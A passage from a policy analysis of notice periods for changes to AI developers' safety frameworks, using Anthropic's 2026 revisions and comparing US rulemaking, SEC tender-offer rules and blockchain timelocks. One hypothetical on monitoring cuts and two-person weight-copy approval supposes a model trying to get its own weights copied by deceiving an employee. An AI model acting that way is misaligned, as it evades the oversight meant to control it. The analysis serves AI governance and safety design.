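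Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of July 15. Anthropic concluded in the report that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

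The result was so close to two that the choice of comparison could decide the answer, and Anthropic had made the comparison stricter a week earlier. It said the new wording responded to issues raised in discussion. It also declared the stricter threshold met just four months later, which counts against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid the label. But a 60-day notice period would have required the August report to use the older wording, and the case that the threshold had been crossed would have been at least as strong.

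The practical effect might have been small. A crossing would have required outside review if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report, but METR reviewed the relevant section anyway.

### Five versions under full restarts

Suppose Anthropic had owed notice for each version, had published each one on the date it actually took effect, and every amendment had restarted the notice period for the whole text. The table shows when each version's notice period would have ended if no amendment had interrupted it.

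| Version | Published | Days since previous version | End of a 30-day wait | End of a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | – | March 26 | April 25 |
| 3.1 | April 2 | 37 | May 2 | June 1 |
| 3.2 | April 29 | 27 | May 29 | June 28 |
| 3.3 | May 26 | 27 | June 25 | July 25 |
| 3.4 | July 8 | 43 | August 7 | September 6 |

Under full restarts, a version takes effect only if its notice period ends before the next amendment. With 60 days' notice, Anthropic would have amended each of the first four versions before its notice period ended, and nothing would have taken effect until September 6, 194 days after the first publication. Restarts account for 134 of those days. The longest gap between versions was 43 days, so with any notice period longer than that, none of the five would have taken effect by July 8.

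A 30-day notice would have worked better, though still oddly. Version 3.0 would have taken effect on March 26, a week before Anthropic published version 3.1. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 would each have been three days from taking effect when the next version restarted the notice period, so the changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 would all have taken effect on June 25. Readers would have waited 84 days for the clearer research threshold, and the Trust would have waited 57 days for its new powers.

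Every change in version 3.2 tightened the policy. Under the 60-day rule, publishing it would still have moved the effective date of the whole rewrite from June 1 to June 28. At the invented cost of $5 million a day used earlier for a delayed loosening, giving more power to its outside trustees would have cost Anthropic $135 million. Anthropic could have avoided this cost by waiting to strengthen the Trust until the rewrite was in force.

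Anthropic would surely have behaved differently under such a rule. It could have held every correction until version 3.0 took effect on April 25, then published them together. The flaw in the research threshold would then have stayed in the text for at least 23 days after Anthropic had a correction ready. The 194 days therefore show how badly the rule fits the way Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, but they are a poor forecast of how long a developer would actually wait.

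Some critics of version 3.0 might welcome the longer wait, because it would have kept the old promise in force. Anthropic would still have been under version 2.2 in July, when METR thinks the newer research threshold was plausibly crossed. Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky believed that meeting its requirements would have meant pausing or slowing down. But whether Anthropic faced that choice would have depended on whether it had corrected an ambiguity in April, and such a correction has nothing to do with how dangerous its models were in July. If the old promise should have lasted six more months, a longer notice period would have been a more honest way to extend it.

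### What goes wrong without restarts

If amendments never restart the notice period, a developer can publish a mild proposal and replace it with a severe one just before the period ends. Suppose a developer proposes on March 1 to show its unredacted risk reports to fewer employees. With 60 days' notice, the change takes effect on April 30. On April 28, the developer amends the proposal to also remove the filters that block help with biological weapons. The public then has only two days to consider the removal of the filters before it takes effect.

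A developer could even keep a trivial proposal pending at all times and add whatever changes it needed before a launch. The notice period would then still formally apply but have no practical effect.

Anthropic's dates show how this could happen without bad intent. A 60-day notice period for version 3.3, published on May 26, would have ended on July 25. If Anthropic had treated version 3.4 as an amendment to version 3.3 and the notice period had not restarted, the narrower research threshold would have taken effect with 17 days' notice.

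A minimum wait after any amendment would limit the abuse. With a 14-day minimum, version 3.1 would not have delayed version 3.0, because Anthropic published the amendment 23 days before April 25. In the invented example, the developer would have had to wait until May 12 to remove its filters. Fourteen days is better than two, but still far short of 60 for the most dangerous part of the proposal.

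### Restarting the wait only for weaker clauses

A partial restart can instead work clause by clause, with a separate 60-day notice period for each loosened clause. Tightenings and neutral changes apply as soon as the text they amend is in force, and doubtful changes count as loosenings. For simplicity, the calculation treats version 3.0 as a single loosening, although its new reports could have started earlier.

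| Text | Published | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 | February 24 | April 25 |
| Research threshold and internal feedback (3.1) | April 2 | June 1 |
| Powers and briefings for the Trust (3.2) | April 29 | April 29 |
| Weapons threshold and analyses of single models (3.3) | May 26 | July 25 |
| Disclosure of redactions (3.4) | July 8 | July 8 |
| Research threshold, staff access, reporting dates and divided reviews (3.4) | July 8 | September 6 |

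The last effective date is still September 6, but it now applies to only four late changes. The rewrite takes effect 134 days earlier than under full restarts, and the Trust gets its powers immediately. The public still has 60 days to examine every clause that might be weaker. Under the same method with 30 days' notice, version 3.1's research threshold would take effect on May 2 and version 3.4's on August 7.

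Until an amended clause takes effect, some earlier wording has to apply. Between April 25 and June 1, the research threshold could follow the wording in version 2.2 or in version 3.0. Version 2.2's wording would fit badly, because it triggered a set of safeguards that version 3.0 had removed. Version 3.0's wording seems the better choice, since the public would have had the full 60 days to examine it. Anthropic would have to use a definition it knew to be ambiguous for 37 days, but it could publish its intended reading and voluntarily follow that reading wherever it was stricter.

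If one part of a revised clause takes effect before the rest, the result can be a rule that nobody proposed. In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the damage a weapon must threaten for the threshold to apply, and raised the level of help a model must give. If only the lower damage level had applied at once, then for 60 days the threshold would have covered any model that significantly helped a team make a weapon as harmful as COVID-19. That is stricter than the text before or after the change, so both parts should take effect together after the notice period.

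The resulting policy would also be hard to follow. On July 10, most of version 3.0 would have been in force alongside the research threshold from 3.1, the Trust's powers from 3.2 and the redaction rule from 3.4, while the weapons threshold would still have had its February wording. The developer should have to publish a single current text that gives the date each pending clause will take effect.

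The number of notice periods depends heavily on who decides whether a clause is weaker. Of Anthropic's 14 changes, five look like loosenings and three are mixed or unclear, so eight would each have had their own notice period. If the developer could classify its own changes, it could avoid most of those periods.

An amendment should also be compared with the pending proposal, not only with the text in force. Suppose a developer proposes to cut its safety tests from four a year to one, and critics persuade it to keep two. Two tests are still fewer than four, but the amendment is stricter than the proposal people have already examined. Restarting the notice period would penalise the developer for listening to its critics. If it had first proposed two tests and then changed the number to one, that clause should get a new notice period. The same distinction applies when US agencies amend a proposed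 rule or bidders amend a takeover offer.

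## When an amended proposal restarts the clock in US rulemaking and takeover bids

A 60-day notice period that restarted with every amendment would have delayed Anthropic's 2026 rewrite until September. Without any restarts, a developer could add its most dangerous change in the last two days of the period. US law deals with the same problem in rulemaking and takeover bids. A federal agency that changes a proposed regulation must take public comments again if people could not have foreseen the change. A company that changes the terms of a takeover bid must give shareholders extra time, and the amount depends on how important the change is.

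### How long a new federal rule waits

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public and then publishes a final rule. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. The agency must generally wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before putting it into effect.

A different law, the Congressional Review Act, requires a major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, to wait at least 60 days before taking effect. Agencies must report their rules to Congress, which can overturn them through a fast-track procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains. Agencies can skip these waits for "good cause", an exception meant mainly for urgent rules.

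The 30-day wait gives people who must obey a new rule time to prepare, so the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that relieve a restriction. If an agency stops requiring factories to test their smoke filters, it still has to take comments first, but the final rule can take effect on the day of publication unless it is a major rule. An AI notice period would apply to loosened commitments because it exists for outsiders who might object to them. In federal rulemaking, outsiders can object during the comment period.

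### The logical outgrowth test

An agency can adopt a final rule that differs from its proposal without seeking new comments, as long as the final rule is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. A memo from the Department of Transportation (2024) traces the phrase to *South Terminal Corp. v. EPA*, a 1974 appeals court case. The challengers complained that the final plan differed so radically from the proposal that they had no meaningful warning of it. The court said an agency "may and should draw on the comments tendered" when it shapes a final rule.

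The Supreme Court applied the test in *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007). Evelyn Coke cared for elderly and sick people in their homes and sued her employer for unpaid minimum and overtime wages, according to Quimbee's *Long Island Care v. Coke*. Federal wage law exempted domestic workers who provided "companionship services", and a Labor Department regulation applied this exemption to workers employed by agencies as well as by families.

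In 1974, the Department proposed to deny the exemption to larger agencies, which would then have had to pay their workers minimum and overtime wages. The final rule of 1975 instead exempted the workers of every agency. Coke argued that the Department had not given the public proper notice of that outcome.

The Court unanimously disagreed. The proposal showed that the Department was considering how to treat these workers, and an agency may adopt or withdraw a proposal it is considering. Interested people could therefore have foreseen that the Department might exempt everyone. The Court described the test's aim as "fair notice", according to the Department of Transportation's memo.

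The mine safety regulator lost a similar argument in 2005, in an opinion published by Justia. It had proposed new ventilation rules for coal mines and said it was not proposing a maximum air speed, because research indicated that a cap would make safety problems worse. Its final rule capped the speed at 500 feet per minute. Jim Walter Resources, a mining company, challenged the cap, and a federal appeals court struck it down because the regulator had never warned the public that it was reconsidering.

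Both agencies reversed a position they had taken in their proposals, so the size of the change does not explain why only one lost. Anyone who read the Labor Department's proposal knew that the treatment of agency workers was undecided. But a mining company that read the ventilation proposal would have concluded that a cap had been ruled out, and would have had no reason to submit evidence against one.

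An agency cannot rely on commenters to give notice for it. In *Shell Oil v. EPA*, the Environmental Protection Agency had adopted two hazardous-waste rules that were missing from its proposal. It argued that people could have foreseen the rules because some comments seemed to anticipate them. The court rejected this argument, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). An AI developer might argue the same way if it loosened a safety commitment further than it had proposed and critics on a forum had already speculated about the change. Under the logical outgrowth test, their speculation would not count as notice.

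### Whether the test discourages better rules

The test can give an agency a reason to ignore good advice. If a comment persuades the agency that its proposal is badly flawed, fixing the flaw may require a new comment round or provoke a lawsuit, whereas adopting the original draft carries no such risk. The agency could also write a proposal vague enough to cover almost any final rule. Kovacs (2018) argues more broadly in *Rules About Rulemaking* that requirements invented by judges have left agencies less able to respond to changing circumstances.

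Defenders of the logical outgrowth test can reply that it exists partly so that agencies can learn from comments, and that requiring new comments after every change would discourage improvement far more. In *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, Levin defends a related requirement that judges also developed, the duty to answer comments. He accepts that courts can take such requirements too far, but finds that they have kept this one within manageable limits and that most practitioners accept the result. His argument supports the logical outgrowth test only by analogy.

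A bigger problem for AI frameworks is that a developer with a 30-day notice period needs to know within days whether a change passed the test, but nobody may know for years. The Labor Department issued its exemption in 1975, and the Supreme Court settled the question of notice in 2007. Posivak recounts in *More on Today's Opinion in Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* that Coke's case alone had been moving through the federal appeals courts since March 2003.

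### How takeover bids handle a change of terms

A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders by a deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14e-1, *Unlawful tender offer practices*, requires the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, a figure still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. If the bidder changes the price or the percentage of shares it wants, the bidder must keep the offer open for at least 10 business days after announcing the change.

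The SEC explained both periods in *Tender Offers* (1979), when it introduced them. It argued that very short offers make fraud easier and make shareholders more likely to decide hastily on incomplete information. Mailing documents to shareholders, sometimes through brokers and banks, also used up part of the offer period. The target company had 10 business days to state its position on the bid, so the 20-day minimum left shareholders time to consider that position. The 10 days after a price increase would give them a realistic chance to evaluate the new offer without unduly hindering the bidder.

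The two periods run at the same time. If a bidder raises its price on business day 8, the 10 days end within the original 20, so the deadline does not move. A change on day 15 would extend the offer by about a week, so bidders have a reason to change their terms early.

At first, the 10-day period did not apply to price cuts. A bidder that wanted to pay less had to end its offer and start a new one, which amounted to a full restart. In a release in the Federal Register (1986), the SEC replaced this requirement with the 10-day period that applied to price increases.

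In the same release, the SEC let shareholders withdraw their shares until the offer ended. A shareholder who had accepted $50 a share could take the shares back if the bidder cut the price to $45. This right to withdraw made a shorter wait less risky. People affected by a weaker AI framework have no comparable way to withdraw, which is a reason to give them longer notice than the SEC gives shareholders.

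Other changes call for different amounts of time. *Dissemination of certain tender offers by the use of stockholder list* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives these periods for offers that pay in newly registered securities.

| Change to the bid | Time the offer must stay open afterwards |
|---|---|
| Price or percentage of shares sought | 10 business days |
| Purchase of extra shares amounting to less than 2% of the class | No extension |
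| Another material change almost as important as price | Up to 10 business days, under SEC guidance |
| Another material change | 5 business days as a general rule, under SEC guidance |
| Replacement of a prospectus that was materially deficient, when the bidder pays in registered securities | 20 business days |

The guidance on other material changes covers new information and new terms. In March 2025, SEC staff added that less than five days may be enough for an all-cash offer if shareholders still have time to consider the information, according to Akin Gump's *SEC Publishes Revised C&DI Related to Lock-Up Agreements in Business Combinations*.

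An AI notice rule could usefully treat information the same way. In the hypothetical proposal about Astra, OpenAI's main evidence would have appeared two weeks into the notice period. Under the SEC's approach, publishing such evidence near the end of the period could extend it. The last row of the table suggests a stricter rule for misleading explanations. If a developer's original account of a loosening left out something essential, the full notice period should start again when the developer publishes a corrected account.

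The exception for small purchases would be harder to copy. A bidder that offered to buy 51% of a company's shares and received 52.9% could buy all 52.9% without extending the offer, because the extra 1.9% is below the 2% limit. A developer could not apply the same limit to most safeguards, because they have no unit for measuring a 2% change.

The SEC's drafting of the 1986 rule also bears on whether repeated comment rounds discourage improvements to a proposal. In July 1985, the SEC proposed requiring bidders to pay every shareholder the highest price *offered* to any of them. Three commenters suggested using the highest price *paid* instead, so that a bidder could lower its price without starting over. The SEC agreed and put the revised version out for comment in January 1986.

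Some commenters asked whether small extra purchases would trigger the 10 days, and the SEC added the 2% exception to the final rule that July without another round of comment. It accepted good advice at both stages, but the larger change added about six months. One example cannot show how often agencies leave a flaw in place to avoid such a delay.

### The shorter periods allowed since April 2026

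On April 16, 2026, SEC staff issued an order cutting the minimum time that some tender offers must stay open from 20 business days to 10 (SEC, 2026). WilmerHale expects the order to cover most negotiated, all-cash tender offers for US public companies (*SEC Exemptive Order Authorizes Accelerated Tender Offers*, 2026). The bidder must announce a change in price or size by 9 a.m. on the fifth business day before the deadline, and any other material change by 9 a.m. on the second business day before it. Staff cited market inefficiencies, better technology and the risk that markets move while an offer is open. They may modify or withdraw the order.

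To use the shorter period, the bidder must offer a fixed cash price for all the shares, under an agreement with the target company. The target must also file and distribute its response by 5:30 p.m. on the first business day after the offer opens, instead of within 10 business days. If a rival announces a competing bid, the first offer must stay open for at least 20 business days from its start.

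A similar arrangement might work for AI frameworks. A developer could give shorter notice if independent assessors had already reviewed its proposal and published their opinion on the first day. If any assessor objected, the full period would apply. Without such a review, a loosening more closely resembles a hostile bid, because nobody on the other side has examined or agreed to it. Electronic delivery is also a weaker reason for a short wait here, since it saves the days once spent posting documents but not the weeks experts may need to check safety evidence.

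### One framework proposal amended in three ways

Suppose a developer has two safeguards for a dangerous model. Automated monitors check all the work that the model does inside the company, and two employees must approve every copy of its weights. On June 1, the developer proposes to check only 50% of the work, with 30 days' notice, so the change is due to take effect on July 1. On June 21, which is day 20, it amends the proposal in one of three ways:

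- It raises the share from 50% to 75%, which is a tightening compared with the proposal.
- It lowers the share from 50% to 10%, which is a deeper cut to the same safeguard.
- It keeps the 50% and also drops the two-person approval, which is a cut to a second safeguard.

Under a rule based on logical outgrowth, a foreseeable amendment keeps the original date, and an unforeseeable one starts a new 30-day period that ends on July 21. Under a rule based on takeover bids, an important change must be public for at least 10 business days, or 14 calendar days if there is no holiday. That period ends on July 5. For simplicity, the table treats the level of protection as the framework's equivalent of price.

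| Amendment on June 21 | Effective date under the logical outgrowth test | Effective date under the takeover rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check 75% | July 1 | July 5 |
| Check 10% | July 1 if foreseeable, otherwise July 21 | July 5 |
| Check 50% and drop the two-person approval | July 1 for the monitoring, July 21 for the approval | July 5 |

The logical outgrowth test handles the tightening better than the takeover rule does. Anyone who read the proposal could foresee that the developer might partly return to the old text, much as the Labor Department withdrew part of its proposal. The takeover rule adds four days because it counts a price increase as a change, just like a cut. Shareholders who were going to refuse a low offer need time to decide whether to accept a better one. Nobody has to make such a decision about a framework, so the extra days would serve no purpose.

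Letting a developer tighten its proposal without restarting the clock tempts it to start with an extreme one. The developer could propose to check nothing, then on day 29 propose to check 10% and call this a concession. The public would not lack notice, since it would have had 29 days to object to something worse, but critics might have spent that time attacking a version the developer never meant to adopt. Requiring the developer to justify the exact level it proposes would make this tactic harder.

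The deeper cut, to 10% instead of 50%, is the hardest of the three cases to judge. The developer could argue that it had already put the amount of monitoring up for discussion and that every objection to 50% applies even more strongly to 10%. But someone who found 50% acceptable would have had no reason to object to the original proposal. If that proposal had said that checking less than half would be unsafe, the case would resemble the mining regulator's air-speed cap, and a new 30-day period would clearly be necessary.

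The restart could, however, delay only the new part of the cut. By July 1, the public would have had a full month to consider 50%, so monitoring could fall to that level on schedule and then to 10% on July 21. This works for safeguards that a developer can measure, such as the share of work checked or the number of tests a year. If the change is to wording, it is safer to restart the notice period for the whole clause.

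The second safeguard needs its own 30 days because a proposal about monitoring gives readers no reason to think about who can copy the weights. The two cuts may also be more dangerous together. A model that tried to get its own weights copied would face less monitoring and would need to deceive only one employee. If the approval rule stays in force until July 21, readers have time to consider the combination before it applies. Under the takeover rule, they would have 14 days. If the developer managed to present the change to the approval rule as less significant, the required 5 business days would end on June 28, and the original date of July 1 would not change.

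The example borrows only the test for repeating a comment round. If the developer copied the whole federal procedure, it would take comments for 30 days, publish a final text and then wait another 30 days. The tightening would take effect on July 31, and the cut to the second safeguard on August 20. The developer would have time to revise the text after reading the comments, but the wait would double.

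The delay also depends on when the amendment is made and which rule applies. If the notice period is *N* days and the amendment comes on day *d*, a full restart delays the proposal by *d* days. An extension that guarantees at least *e* days after the amendment delays it by *d* + *e* − *N* days, or not at all if that figure is negative.

| Day of the amendment, with 30 days' notice | Delay from a full restart | Delay from a 14-day minimum |
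|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | None |
| 20 | 20 days | 4 days |
| 29 | 29 days | 13 days |

The minimum time left after an important amendment should be longer when the notice period is longer. The SEC's 10-day minimum is half its standard 20-day period. Keeping that proportion would give outsiders at least 15 days after such an amendment if the notice period is 30 days, and at least 45 days if it is 90.

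### Who classifies an amendment

In both rulemaking and takeover bids, the party that makes a change is the first to decide whether it restarts the clock. An agency decides whether its final rule needs another comment round, and the SEC's 2026 order leaves the bidder responsible for compliance. But a court can strike down the agency's rule, and the SEC can act against the bidder. If no court or regulator oversees an AI framework, a developer that gets this decision wrong faces only criticism.

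Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current procedures, the executives who propose or approve framework changes would also make this decision. In the example, they would be choosing between July 1 and July 21 for a change they wanted.

Treating doubtful amendments as loosenings would limit this conflict of interest by leaving less to decide. An amendment to a definition of dramatic AI progress would usually restart the wait for that clause, because comparing the old and new definitions takes judgement, unlike comparing 75% with 50%.

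Someone other than the proposers should decide disputed cases, and should be chosen before any proposal is pending. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most obvious candidate because it already approves the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. But the Board also consults it on framework changes, so it might have to classify an amendment it helped shape. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be a poor choice because the chief executive can overrule it. An outside assessor such as METR would be more independent, although it relies on the company for access.

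The rule could give this reviewer five days to publish a decision with reasons, and restart the notice period if the reviewer missed that deadline. The reviewer could not force the developer to wait, but employees, customers and journalists would know if the developer went ahead despite the reviewer's decision.

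## Delay rules in blockchain governance

If an AI developer ignored its own notice period, an outside reviewer could only complain. Some blockchain projects avoid this problem by enforcing the wait in software. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so no single company can rewrite it. It can hold programs, called smart contracts, which run as written and often control large sums of their users' money. Many projects let the owners of a particular token vote on changes to these programs, usually with one vote per token.

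A change that wins the vote goes into a timelock, a contract that holds it for a set time before anyone can run it. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money in the meantime. Compound applies one process to every change, while other projects base the delay on how long users need to withdraw, or extend it as opposition grows.

### One week for every change at Compound

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. Users deposit tokens to earn interest or to borrow against them, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes. Compound requires a two-day review, a three-day vote and two days in the timelock, so any change takes at least a week. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.

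*SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on projects of this kind, explains why a wait is needed before voting starts. An attacker could use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, to hold an enormous number of votes for an instant. Any delay defeats this attack. But many token holders have not assigned their votes to anyone, and they need much longer to do so if they want to stop a malicious proposal. The right length therefore depends on what people have to do before the wait ends.

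The timelock's code sets a minimum delay of two days, and Compound can choose any delay from that minimum up to 30 days, according to cursedid0l, a technical guide to the contract. An AI notice rule needs a similar minimum. If a developer could cut its notice period from 30 days to zero with immediate effect, it could then loosen any other commitment without notice. Shortening the notice period should itself count as a loosening and take effect only after the full old period has passed.

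Compound's software has functions to propose, queue, run and cancel a change, but none to amend one. A proposer who finds a mistake has to cancel the proposal and submit a new one, which restarts the week. OpenZeppelin's timelock, a common design, identifies each queued change by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. Altering the contents produces a different hash, so the altered version has to be scheduled as a new change.

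This is a full restart, and it prevents disputes about whether an amendment was important enough to trigger one. Restarts are practical for Compound because each adds only about a week. Under a 60-day notice, restarts could have added months to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

### The faulty reward update of 2021

Compound rewards its users with COMP. Proposal 62 was meant to allow separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers, but it contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

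| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21 | A community developer submits Proposal 62 |
| September 29 | Proposal 62 takes effect, and users start claiming excess COMP |
| Within hours of the bug's discovery | Another member submits Proposal 63, which would switch off all COMP rewards |
| October 6 | The proposer cancels Proposal 63 |
| October 8 | Proposal 64 fixes the bug |

The submission date comes from *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* (Tom's Hardware), and the rest comes from *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (Compound Digest, 2021).

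On the first night, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that users had claimed as much as 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) put the total above $90 million by October 1. By October 14, according to Compound Digest, users had returned 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000, while another 130,000 had never left the contract. Users had therefore claimed about 363,000 COMP in total, including roughly 195,000 after the first night's report, worth about $58 million at that night's price. The bug did not put users' deposits at risk.

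Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had a tool to switch off the rewards and that any change needed the seven-day process, NewsBTC reported. Compound has a Pause Guardian, an address that can immediately disable new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral), but it could not pause reward claims. The guardian also cannot switch disabled functions back on or stop users from withdrawing or repaying. Blockworks noted that Compound had adopted the delay partly to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through.

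The wait did have one benefit, which was that it gave the proposer of Proposal 63 time to cancel it. The proposal had won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but it would have broken several outside services that claimed COMP for their users. Proposal 64 avoided this problem. Given the seven-day minimum, its proposer must have submitted it by about October 1, while Proposal 63 was still pending. If he had waited for the cancellation on October 6, the fix could not have run before October 13. Still, a few days of broken services would probably have cost less than the COMP that users claimed in the meantime.

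The same process had failed to catch the original bug. Proposal 62 was public for eight days and passed by 729,781 votes to none. In terms of the break-even condition, the wait was unlikely to reveal this mistake and then made it expensive to repair. Afterwards, Compound's members discussed testing and simulating proposals more thoroughly, which would have helped more than a longer wait.

Compound applied the same delay to a change that paid out money and to the change that would have stopped the payments. An AI notice rule that delayed every framework change would repeat this error. If a developer found that a new threshold let a dangerous model through, it would have to give 30 days' notice before adopting a stricter one.

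The gap in the Pause Guardian's powers suggests that it is safer to exempt every tightening and delay only loosenings than to list the safeguards a developer may strengthen at once. Such a list would probably leave out a safeguard that later mattered. One of Compound's members also suggested a rollback mechanism, which would let the community reverse a flawed change. The equivalent for an AI framework would be a standing right to return to the previous, stricter text on the same day.

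### Leaving users time to withdraw

Ethereum is slow and expensive to use directly, so many people move their tokens to a rollup, a cheaper network that processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum. A rollup's operators could in principle take or freeze those tokens by changing its software. L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, therefore checks whether users can leave before an unwanted change takes effect.

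L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* calculates an exit window:

exit window = upgrade delay − time needed to withdraw.

L2BEAT rates the time users have to react to an upgrade, which is the notice period minus the time a withdrawal takes. It gives a green rating for at least 30 days, yellow for at least seven but less than 30, and red for less than seven. L2BEAT began subtracting withdrawal time in December 2023, and doing so can change a rating considerably. If operators announce an upgrade 10 days ahead and a withdrawal takes seven, users have only three days to notice the upgrade and decide what to do, so the rating is red instead of yellow.

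The withdrawal times in the table come from Base's *Faster Withdrawals*. Base, a large rollup, has cut its standard withdrawal time from seven days to five and also offers a one-day option. The table shows the upgrade delay a rollup would need for each withdrawal time, not Base's actual upgrade delay.

| Time needed to withdraw | Upgrade delay for a 7-day window | Upgrade delay for a 30-day window |
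|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 days | 37 days |
| 5 days | 12 days | 35 days |
| 1 day | 8 days | 31 days |

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* uses the same windows to grade how far a rollup has moved beyond its operators' control. Stage 1 requires seven days and Stage 2 requires 30. At Stage 1, a Security Council of at least eight people can still upgrade the software instantly if 75% of them agree. At Stage 2, the council may act only on bugs that the blockchain itself can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

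An emergency exception to an AI notice rule could likewise cover only events that outsiders can verify, such as a published security flaw in monitoring software that the old text requires the developer to run.

L2BEAT can withhold a good rating from a rollup, but it has no power to make the rollup wait before upgrading. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, a 2025 study that IPTF cites in its guidance on withdrawals, found that 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. Most projects chose not to have a wait when it was optional. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI currently guarantee no notice before loosening their safety commitments.

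### A delay that grows with opposition

Ethereum pays rewards to people who lock up its currency, ether, as a security deposit. Lido pools these deposits and gives each depositor a token, stETH, that represents their share. The owners of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software, so they can approve a change that puts other people's deposits at risk.

A fixed timelock would not protect Lido's depositors well, because Ethereum handles withdrawals through a single queue that can take weeks or months to clear. Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance* argued that no preset delay could guarantee every depositor time to withdraw. A delay long enough for the longest queue would also hold up every routine change.

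Lido instead lets the delay vary. As Lido's *Governance Stack* explains, a proposal that meets no opposition waits three days and can run 24 hours later. Depositors who object can lock their stETH in a special contract. Once they have locked 1% of all stETH, the delay becomes at least five days, and it grows in proportion to the amount locked, up to 45 days at 10%. For an opposing share of *s* percent between those two points, the formula is:

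delay in days = 5 + 40 × (*s* − 1) / 9.

| Share of stETH locked in opposition | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
| 3% | about 14 days |
| 5.5% | 25 days |
| 8% | about 36 days |
| 10% | 45 days |

If depositors still have at least 10% locked when the 45 days end, no change can take effect until they have withdrawn their money. Until then, LDO holders can cancel the proposal, so the growing delay also gives them time to back down.

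Depositors who force this exit must wait at least another 60 days for their ether, which discourages people from blocking changes for fun or profit. The wait grows by 15 days with each consecutive forced exit, up to 180 days.

Two outside teams tested these numbers, according to an analysts' note on the settings for Lido's *Dual Governance*. One team, CollectifDAO, simulated depositors with different reaction speeds and found that the first threshold worked reliably between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, too few large holders would need to cooperate to obstruct Lido's governance, and above it, depositors were much less likely to reach the threshold. The other team, 20squares, used game theory and concluded that the system mostly worked as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but might not when a proposal's consequences were less clear. Most disputed changes to AI frameworks have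 these less clear consequences.

Dual governance went live on July 4, 2025, and its growing delay has yet to be tested in a real dispute. Neither the timeline in Lido's *Dual Governance* overview nor Lido's *GOOSE-2025 & EGGs-2025 Final Report* mentions opposition reaching 1%. The threat of a long delay may have discouraged bad proposals, or there may not have been any.

The system's complexity caused trouble early on. Nine days after the launch, a security researcher reported a bug that would have let anyone extend the final exit stage repeatedly, blocking withdrawals and new decisions. According to Lido's *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)*, an emergency committee was ready to switch the system off if opposition reached 1%. Lido's *Dual Governance Security Upgrade Plan* reports that the permanent fix went to a vote on September 3 and took effect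 on September 12.

The repair took 61 days. Most of that time went to development and testing, and the built-in delay accounted for only the last few days. Compound fixed its own bug in nine days but lost millions because it could not contain the problem in the meantime.

### Pausing at once and restarting slowly

In March 2026, a researcher found a flaw in a bridge that carries a form of stETH to another network. Lido paused deposits on March 3. Resuming them required a software upgrade, a vote that ran until at least April 11 and then the dual governance delay, according to Lido's *[Security Bulletin] Batched Immunefi-reported Weakness Disclosure* (2026). Deposits were off for more than five weeks. The pause had little effect, because nobody had made a deposit in the week before it.

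Compound lacked this asymmetry in 2021, but the asymmetry may also make developers hesitate to add safeguards. If a developer adds one in a hurry and later finds it excessive, removing it counts as a loosening and has to wait.

Lido's second kind of pause, the GateSeal, avoids the problem. It lets a committee freeze withdrawals and other crucial functions at once, without waiting for a vote that could take several days. Each GateSeal works only once, and the functions restart automatically after 11 days unless LDO holders vote to extend the pause. Lido set the length at twice the time its voters need to react, plus one day. That implies a reaction time of five days and leaves room for a second vote if too few people take part in the first.

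An AI developer could likewise announce a tightening as temporary and publish its end date at the start. Returning to the old text on that date would need no further notice, since readers would already know about it. A developer might label every tightening temporary so that it could reverse any of them without further notice, but the public would be no worse off than if the developer had never tightened the text. The exemption should cover only a return to the earlier wording, and anything weaker than that wording would need the full notice period.

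### What an AI notice rule could borrow

L2BEAT and Lido both base their delay rules on how long affected people need to act. For an AI framework, outsiders need time to notice and examine a proposed loosening, and the developer's board needs time to consider their comments. The first public objection to Anthropic's 2025 security change came nine days after the change took effect, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. If the board then needed 10 days, an invented figure, the total would be 49 days.

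L2BEAT's subtraction is also useful for AI notice periods. The time outsiders really have is the notice period minus any days that pass before the developer publishes its main evidence, as in the hypothetical loosening for Astra.

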